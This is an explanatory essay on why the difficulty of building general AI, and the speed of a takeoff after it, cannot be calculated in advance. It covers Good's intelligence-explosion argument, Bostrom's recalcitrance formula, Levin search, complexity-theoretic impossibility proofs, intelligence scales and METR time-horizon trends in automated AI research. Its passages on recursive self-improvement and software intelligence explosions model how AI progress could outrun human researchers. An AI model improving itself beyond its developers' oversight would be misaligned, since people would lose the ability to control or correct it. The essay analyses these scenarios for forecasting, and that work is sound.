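# Why the Difficulty of Building General Intelligence Is Hard to Estimate

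## The question, and why forecasts of fast progress depend on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a capable human. The difficulty of building one is the labour, computing and time that a given kind of builder, starting from given knowledge, would need. Nobody can calculate this in advance. People have nevertheless forecast when AGI will arrive since the 1960s, and many of them have also forecast that AI will then progress rapidly from human level to far above it. The second forecast also depends on how much work it takes to improve a system that is already as capable as its makers, which nobody can calculate either.

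Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can shift by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

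Besides their own time, AI builders work mainly with compute and algorithms. Compute is computing work, which engineers count in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), or the hardware that does the work. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows. The most important ones in AI are those a system uses to learn from data and those the trained system uses to produce its answers. A better algorithm achieves the same ability with less compute, so builders can substitute one for the other up to a point. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "software" for algorithms together with data, code and the working methods of AI research and development (R&D).

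Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow one lasts years or decades. The fast scenario that researchers now discuss most is the software intelligence explosion, in which software advances made by AI are enough to keep AI progress accelerating while computing hardware and human staff stay fixed. Chan and colleagues single out software because a developer can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips depend on factories and construction, which take longer.

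### Good's argument and the quantity it leaves out

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

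An intelligence explosion needs more than one round of improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the implicit step: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the last. Ord follows recent usage in calling this loop recursive self-improvement, and deliberately includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. This is sensible, because Good's premises imply only that the second machine improves on the first, not by how much or how soon. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement, however many rounds followed.

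Good also judged that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, as quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. No such machine was built, which suggests that Good underestimated how hard it would be to build the first one, but doesn't show how quickly it could improve itself once built.

### Two difficulties

Reaching human-level intelligence and improving on it are separate problems, and either can be hard while the other is easy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the example of whole brain emulation, which means making a working software copy of a particular brain. The first emulations would be hard to make because engineers would have to scan brain tissue in extreme detail and interpret the images, which would take a lot of expensive equipment. After the first human-level emulations, Bostrom expects improvement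 to get easier for a while, because engineers could adjust software instead of building more scanners. This account comes from *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on takeoff.

The opposite arrangement is just as coherent. A system that learns by imitating people might reach roughly human level easily, since people have left an enormous record of their thinking, and then stall because that record contains no thinking better than any human's. Chan and colleagues raise a version of this worry, noting that AI progress has relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations, and that humans may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. In mathematics and coding, developers can get around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. It remains unclear how well this method works where feedback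 is slow or noisy, as it often is in biology.

Easy gains used to reach human-level AI are also no longer available to improve it further. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading the whole internet or running on much more hardware. One participant in the reading group's discussion objected that builders would probably have used up both on the way to human level. The objection has held up well for reading, at least, since developers trained today's models on internet text from the start. An easy route to human level may be easy because it uses gains that would otherwise have made later progress easy.

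### Bostrom's identity

Bostrom put the second difficulty into a formula:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one further unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies a value for recalcitrance. The obvious way to get that value is to divide the effort spent by the improvement that followed, which can only be done after the work is finished.

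Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers working to turn a human-level system into a clearly better one. They will finish in one year if the work takes 1,000 researcher-years, but in ten years if it takes 10,000. Two forecasters could agree about the staff, the budget and every detail of the starting system, and still be nine years apart because they disagree about how much work is needed.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts at AI R&D, at running costs like today's, the compute of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If one million of them did the research, and their labour simply added up, the easier step would take about nine hours and the harder one less than four days. In practice, the work would take longer because researchers duplicate one another's work, experiments need compute of their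 own, and a large training run can last three months or more. But someone who expects the easier step to keep taking a year has to believe that these obstacles together multiply the labour it needs by about a thousand.

In Bostrom's account, an AI system does a growing share of the work of improving itself. "Crossover" is the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. A system that helps with only a small part of the work may speed it up very little, as *Superintelligence 6* shows with a calculation about Google. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and that its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. A tool that helped with nearly everything its makers do would speed them up much more.

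Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the feedback out as an equation. Let *I* stand for intelligence, and let effort be α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution and β that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}$$

and intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall then let recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence, as it might if a system finds the easy improvements first and has to search harder for each later one. The top and bottom of the fraction now grow together, the rate settles towards a constant, and intelligence climbs by about the same amount every year. The system puts just as much of itself into the work as before, and there is no explosion. Which of the two curves real AI research resembles is an empirical matter, on which the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite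 lean, with wide uncertainty, towards acceleration.

Feedback does not make the speed of progress any less dependent on difficulty. The time needed to get from one level of intelligence to another is the sum, over all the levels between, of recalcitrance divided by effort. If effort depends only on the level the system has reached, multiplying recalcitrance by ten at every level makes this time exactly ten times longer. Bostrom thought that recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall around human level while effort rose, so he judged a takeoff of minutes to days ("fast", in his narrower sense) or of months to years more likely than one of decades. Critics dispute this conclusion.

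Benthall also complained that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. The complaint is fair, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of Bostrom's book, points out that he offered his equations only as illustrations. More recent models often track computational efficiency instead, which is the amount of useful work a system does per unit of compute. Ord observes that this sidesteps the "extremely thorny issues of how to measure intelligence", and that such models strictly describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour; an explosion of intelligence has yet to be modelled.

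### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now do a large part of the work of building AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's set of test tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models manage tasks of about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anthropic, a leading developer, reports that AI systems completed 26% of its R&D work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment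 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The same generation of models is much weaker where success is hard to check. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee. Researchers can now observe part of what Good and Bostrom had to guess at. They can look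 up what it took to get this far and begin to measure how much AI speeds up its own improvement. They cannot yet observe how much work separates these systems from general intelligence, or how recalcitrance behaves in a system above human level in every field at once, because nobody has built either kind of system.

Recent evidence bears more on the difficulty of automating AI research than on the difficulty of keeping progress accelerating afterwards. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though with stated uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could already fully automate AI R&D. Davidson (2026),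 who studies AI takeoff at the research group Forethought, considers automation and later acceleration separately in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings at Anthropic moved Davidson strongly towards expecting full automation of AI R&D soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

The gap between those two updates comes from the feedback loop, which Davidson splits into three links. More capable systems supply more research labour, more labour has to increase total research effort even with compute held fixed, and more effort has to produce still more capable systems. The evidence for the first link was much stronger than Davidson had thought. On the second, a doubling of speed without faster growth in compute rules out the view that scarce compute would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour from the start. Compute could still limit progress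 later, when far more automated researchers need to run experiments on the same machines. The third link looked only a little stronger than before. Davidson concludes that it is still uncertain whether the loop would keep accelerating progress, and adds that automating AI R&D would make progress two to three times faster even if no further acceleration followed.

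## Whether difficulty can be defined and calculated in advance

Physicists could work out what it takes to reach orbit long before anyone went there. Newton's theory of gravity gives the energy that puts one kilogram into a circular orbit:

$$E = GM\left(\frac{1}{R} - \frac{1}{2r}\right)$$

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *r* is the radius of the orbit. At a height of 200 kilometres, the energy is about 32 megajoules, or nine kilowatt-hours. In 1903, 54 years before the first satellite was launched, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that links a rocket's speed to its fuel. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, the rocket must weigh about 13 times as much at launch as it does in orbit, before allowing for air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb.

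This calculation had a specified goal, a builder with known resources, and a theory that linked the two. The goal was to reach a particular speed at a particular height. Engineers could measure the exhaust speed of the available fuels on the ground, then use Newton's laws to calculate how much fuel the goal required. However, the calculation covered only energy and fuel, not how many engineers would have to work for how many years on the pumps, engines and guidance.

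For general intelligence, nobody can do even the equivalent of the fuel calculation. People disagree about the goal, and a phrase such as "virtually any cognitive task" leaves open which tasks count and how reliably a system must do them. The starting point also keeps changing. A laboratory in 2026 has decades of published research, vast amounts of text from the internet and AI systems that do part of its work, so it has much less left to do than I. J. Good's contemporaries had in 1965. The biggest gap is in theory, because there is no equation for calculating the labour and compute needed to produce a given list of abilities.

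The closest thing AI researchers have to a way of calculating the difficulty in advance is scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs that predict how a model's errors in guessing text will fall as its makers add compute and data. Nobody knows which error rate would correspond to general intelligence, or whether any would. Achille and Soatto (2025) also warn in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that plots of accuracy against model size leave out time. A system with enough compute can score well by trying answers until one passes, without having learned much.

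### The shortest program

The theory of computation has an exact measure of how complicated something is. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, now called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A million 1s in a row have a very low complexity, since one line of code prints them, while a million random digits have a high one, because any program that prints them must contain more or less the whole list. Changing the programming language changes the result by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is fixed and hardly matters if the string is long.

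The corresponding figure for general intelligence would be the length of the shortest program that behaves as a general intelligence does. Nobody can calculate this length, and faster computers would not help. Someone with a working program could run every shorter program to see whether any does the same job, but some would still be running after a year, and no general method can tell which of these will eventually finish. The length of a working program is therefore only an upper limit, and a much shorter program might exist.

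Proving that something is complex is even harder. Chaitin showed that a mathematical theory whose axioms take up *N* bits cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity much greater than *N*. *Large Limits to Software Estimation* (Lewis, 2001) explains why. Suppose that a theory with 1,000 bits of axioms could prove that no program shorter than a million bits outputs a particular string. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order of length, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the string it describes. This program would need little more than the 1,000 bits of axioms, so it would be far shorter than the supposed minimum of a million bits. Someone who suspects that intelligence requires a very long program can't expect to prove it with a theory whose axioms are much shorter than that program.

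### The cost of finding a program

Even if we knew the program's length, we would not know how much work it would take to find it. A 128-bit encryption key fits into sixteen bytes, but a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to go through them all.

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a general way of searching for programs and put a limit on its cost. The searcher needs a test that recognises a right answer. It picks a time limit and gives each program of length *L* a fraction 2<sup>−*L*</sup> of that time, so a program that is one bit longer gets half as long to run. If nothing passes the test, the searcher doubles the time limit and starts again. Suppose that a right program has length *L* and takes time *t* to run and test. As Solomonoff explains in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, the whole search then takes at most

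$$\frac{2t}{p} = 2t \times 2^{L}$$

where *p* = 2<sup>−*L*</sup> is the probability of hitting on the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

Each extra bit doubles this limit. Fifty more bits, about the size of six typed characters, multiply it by 2<sup>50</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup>. That increase would turn a one-second search into one lasting about 36 million years.

This method is slow, but Solomonoff showed in an earlier paper, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, that it takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method if the searcher knows only the probability of each candidate. This result doesn't solve most of the problems of AI, though Solomonoff noted that a superficial reader might think it does. It assumes that the probabilities already include everything useful the searcher knows, and someone has to put that knowledge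 there.

Levin search also requires a test that recognizes a correct solution. A computer can check a mathematical proof quickly, but nobody has a quick test for general intelligence. Achille and Soatto, who extend Levin's result to language models, restrict their theory to tasks that have such a test and acknowledge that most real problems are not purely of this kind.

Solomonoff used the ratio *t*/*p* to measure how hard a problem is for a particular machine. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* quotes him as saying he "christened" it conceptual jump size by analogy with human problem solving. It comes closer to a real measure of difficulty than any other formal candidate because it specifies the problem and the machine, and Levin's theorem connects them.

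Conceptual jump size also falls as the machine learns. In an example from Solomonoff, a solution takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup>, so finding it takes about 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or more than 300 years. The machine then learns short codes for patterns that recur in solutions to earlier problems. If these codes halve the length of the new solution, its probability rises to 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the search takes 100 seconds.

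Achille and Soatto prove more generally that each bit of information that past data share with the solution can at most double the speed of a search. Data that supply 50 bits of the solution can therefore make the search up to about 10<sup>15</sup> times faster. Much the same should hold for human builders. How much work they have to do depends less on the length of the finished program than on how much of it they would have to guess, which depends on what they already know.

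Like Bostrom's recalcitrance, a problem's conceptual jump size can be known only after the work of solving it is done. Solomonoff calculates it by taking *p* from a solution that the machine's trainer already has, and uses the result to judge whether the machine is ready for its next lesson. Grace Solomonoff's notes include a question from Alex Solomonoff about how such a machine would learn things that no one knows. He suggested running short searches on all the data one could find, but expected this to be very slow.

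### The genome argument

The human genome seems to offer a way around this problem, since it is a design that already produces general intelligence. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is usually less than a high-definition film. Everything innate that lets people become intelligent has to fit in this space, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. This small size might suggest that general intelligence can't be very hard to design.

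The argument does limit the length of the innate design, but only roughly, because a genome does nothing outside a cell. The cell's chemistry acts as the programming language, and a computer version would have to include some description of it. The genome also leaves out whatever people learn during their lives, which a machine would also have to acquire.

But knowing the maximum length of the design gives us almost no idea how long it would take to find. For a program of 6 billion bits, the factor in Levin's formula is 2 to the power of 6 billion, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Even if only a millionth of the genome, or 6,000 bits, mattered for intelligence, the factor would still be about 10<sup>1,806</sup>. Lewis finds that even a much smaller search, through all program texts of up to 100 bytes, would take more centuries than ordinary number words can express. Testing would add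 more time, since a candidate genome would have to grow into a person before anyone could see how intelligent that person was.

These huge numbers are upper limits on a search by someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and learns nothing from near misses, so they aren't evidence that general intelligence is hard to build, either. Engineers don't work that way, and neither did evolution, which kept partial successes and built on them. A 750-megabyte design could take ten years to find or ten thousand, depending on how much of it the builders can work out without guessing.

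### Lewis on software estimates

Companies estimate the difficulty of new programs all the time. Lewis, who worked at Disney, was responding to promises in handbooks and from vendors to make this a science. He argued that no objective method can produce these estimates, meaning no fixed procedure that independent people could follow to the same answer.

Lewis illustrates the problem with a software company that times its programmers on a set of exercises and finds that each one takes 3.7 hours on average. A customer then asks for an operating system, and the company offers to deliver one in 3.7 hours. The company knows how fast its programmers work, but not how much bigger the new job is. An objective estimate of the time therefore requires an objective estimate of the program's size. Lewis takes the true size of a job to be its Kolmogorov complexity, which no procedure can calculate. Most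 customers would accept an approximation, but he also shows that no procedure can come within a fixed margin of the true size for every program.

That theorem concerns a single method that must work for every program. It doesn't rule out methods that work well on familiar kinds of program, as Lewis accepts. A company that rewrites one of its own programs for a new computer has a good idea of how long the work will take, and the parts of any project that resemble earlier work are easier to estimate than the rest. Lewis recommends judging approximate methods by their track record, which was poor at the time. In one study he cites, a researcher tested four estimation models on 15 large projects that were already finished, and the errors ranged from 85% to more than 700% of the actual development time.

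The argument is also weak because programmers seldom need the shortest program. They stop when they have one that works, and a longer program is often easier to write. Lewis himself cites tests in which programs written to the same specification differed in length by a factor of ten. The labour of writing an adequate program can be fairly predictable even when the length of the shortest one is impossible to calculate. Lewis acknowledges that choosing Kolmogorov complexity as the definition is ultimately a philosophical decision.

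General intelligence benefits less than most projects from these exceptions, because nobody has built it. Lewis observes that even a small unfamiliar routine may take anywhere from a few hours to years to write, since it may be equivalent to an unsolved mathematical problem. A forecaster could therefore estimate 95% of the work accurately and still be wrong about the total by decades.

### Is learning from people intractable?

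Lewis argued that difficulty is impossible to know in advance, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that it can be shown to be prohibitive. They set out to prove that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from human data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow so quickly with the size of the situations the system must handle that realistic cases are out of reach. They concluded that any system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

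The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. Ingenia can collect examples that each pair a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation in bits. The fraction is the score random guessing would get. The program has to beat that score by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia doesn't need to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible. Van Rooij and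 colleagues made these requirements weak on purpose, so that the real problem would be harder than this one.

They then connect this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees examples that each consist of a string of bits and a single answer bit. Either some efficient program below a certain length predicts the answer bit perfectly, or no program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. (Like most such results, this rests on the widely held but unproved assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.)

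Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the examples from the puzzle, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If none did, almost certainly no perfect predictor exists. This would be a fast solution to a puzzle that has none, so a fast learning method cannot exist.

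Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a task in which the examples come from human behaviour, but their proof requires the learning method to work on examples from any source that a computer can quickly sample. A method could fail on Hirahara's puzzle and still learn from people, because human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

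Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The reasoning would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter, and an engineer building a human-like system needs to learn from only one source of data.

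Guerzhoy considers whether a better proof could avoid the mistake by using the idea that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to predict from examples. For instance, people can encrypt a message with a secret key, and no system could learn to predict the output without the key. But nobody would expect a human-like system to do that. People usually need pen and paper for other complicated algorithms, and learning is much easier for a system that sees their working than for one that sees only the result. A repaired proof would also need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the built-in assumptions of learning systems, which can make a particular kind of data much easier to learn.

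Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. Existing systems give further reason to doubt the conclusion. A language model's reply to an ordinary question is far more likely than a random string of letters to be something a person might have written, and Ingenia only has to beat random strings by a modest margin. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that such successes are superficial and cannot extend to situations of real-world complexity. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish this, so the claim would need evidence about human behaviour and about these systems.

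In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a different argument for impossibility. They hold that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They also hold that a machine could never have the models it would need to act in open-ended surroundings, where past patterns do not reliably predict what happens next. They dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data. However, Anthropic reports that its models do a share of the company's own research and development, which leaked test questions could not explain.

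An obvious objection to Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is that people manage in the same surroundings with a finite brain. If a computer could do whatever a brain does, the surroundings would be no obstacle in principle. Defenders of AGI often cite the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject this use of the principle, so the disagreement is about whether brains do anything that computers cannot. If they don't, a machine could have general intelligence, but we couldn't estimate from that alone how much labour, compute or time it would take to build one.

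## Why scales of intelligence do not show the distance left

Forecasters who can't calculate the difficulty of building general intelligence often measure progress towards it instead, and extend the trend. A driver who has used 30 litres of fuel to cover 300 kilometres can similarly estimate that the remaining 200 will take about 20 litres, because every kilometre is equally long, the driver knows where the journey ends, and the rest of the road takes about as much fuel per kilometre as before. A forecaster who estimates the work left before general intelligence this way needs a scale with equal units, and must know where on it general intelligence begins and how much labour, compute or time each further unit will take. Several scales of AI progress meet one of these requirements, but none meets all of them.

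### Definitions that rank systems differently

The broadest scale is the one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score a system by how well it would do in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the system, μ is one environment from the set *E* of all computable environments, and *V* is the total reward, from 0 to 1, the system can expect to earn in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

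An imaginary agent with unlimited compute, which Hutter had already described, earns the highest possible score on this scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, calls this endpoint Universal AI and describes it as well understood in theory. But knowing the top of the scale doesn't help anyone find human level, which could be almost anywhere below it. Nobody can calculate a person's or a machine's score, because no procedure can calculate *K*(μ).

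The scores also depend on the programming language used to write the simulating programs. The choice of language hardly matters for a long string of symbols, but in Legg and Hutter's formula a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the choice can give any computable agent a score close to the maximum, so even the ranking of the systems is open to dispute.

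In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to scoring systems by performance at all. A developer can raise performance with more training data or more built-in knowledge, as the makers of chess programs did, without making the system any better at learning something new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from those it has already encountered. Ord sums this up as capability per unit of input.

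Suppose one system plays 100 games at expert level after practising each one ten million times, while another plays them moderately well after ten tries. The second system performs worse but is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Legg and Hutter's measure counts the rewards a system earns while learning, but it does not adjust for built-in knowledge or compute, so a system that came with the right strategies would score at least as well as one that worked them out. By Chollet's standard, a developer who made a model twice as good by training it on a hundred times as much data might have moved away from general intelligence.

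### Why an agreed ranking is not enough

Ord points out that even if researchers agreed how much weight to give each kind of ability and ranked every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to decide what number to give each system. Far fewer people have noticed this second problem.

Chess shows how much apparent progress depends on the scale used. Elo ratings come from a model in which every player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds by ten. The table, which ignores draws, shows the progress of an imaginary program that starts level with an opponent of fixed strength and gains 100 points a year.

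| Years | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the program's Elo rating rises at a constant rate, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and the number of games it wins hardly rises after the eighth year. Ord notes that some papers contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, although they could just as well have called progress in chess exponential.

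A score can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right, and each year's version gets two percentage points more. It fails once in every 10 tasks at first, then once in 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50. In the fifth year it stops failing, so the time between failures becomes infinite, although accuracy has only risen from 98% to 100%. Ord compares this with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, whose equations gave infinite values at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

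The same problem affects Bostrom's recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Suppose a laboratory builds four systems, and the steps from each to the next take 10, 20 and 40 researcher-years. If the systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, each unit takes twice as much work as the one before, so improvement is getting harder. If they score 1, 2, 4 and 8, every unit takes 10 researcher-years. If they score 1, 4, 13 and 40, the work per unit falls from 3.3 researcher-years to 1.5. All three scales rank the systems in the same order, so a ranking alone doesn't show whether recalcitrance rises or falls.

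Some facts stay the same when the scale changes, including the order of the systems and the 70 researcher-years that the laboratory spent getting from the first to the last. Ord adds that if progress would reach infinity by a certain date on one scale, it would do so by the same date on any similar scale. He calls two scales similar if anything that rises without limit on one also rises without limit on the other, as a number and its logarithm do. (Whether progress could reach infinity by a certain date depends mainly on how short each round of improvement can become.) But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on another. None of the facts that stay the same gives the distance to a system that nobody has built.

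Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI ability has equal units. Each extra degree on a thermometer means the same amount of warming. The better model usually scores higher on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), but a gain of ten percentage points may reflect a large improvement or a small one. Lewis concludes that we cannot tell from such scores whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall".

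Without equal units of intelligence, it is hard even to ask how much compute each unit takes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. This combines yearly growth of about 1.5 times in computing power per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms. They say that nobody can give a definitive answer about how effective compute turns into ability. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential, but if each equal step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, progress is much slower. By Ord's argument, both descriptions could be true of the same models, because the second scale is the logarithm of the first.

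METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before is open to the same objection. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the measurement that METR was free to publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. If a different index gave fewer points for improvements near the top, the same year of work could look like steady progress. METR's conclusion also rests on redacted evidence. Still, "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and nobody knows how many points remain.

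### Time horizons

METR's time horizon gets around some of these problems by expressing ability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

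$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

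METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January with 228 tasks, found that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. After the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

A natural starting point for extending these trends is 16 hours, because the January tasks gave unreliable results for longer horizons. A working month of 160 hours is 10 times as long, which is 3.3 doublings (log<sub>2</sub>10). A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, which is 7.0 doublings.

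| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 131 days | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 110 days | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 89 days | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The November results put recent models at about a working week, or 40 hours, so they have already covered some of this distance. Recent results also support the faster rates. In January the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. By November the horizon was at the top of Cotra's range, although METR measured it on different tasks.

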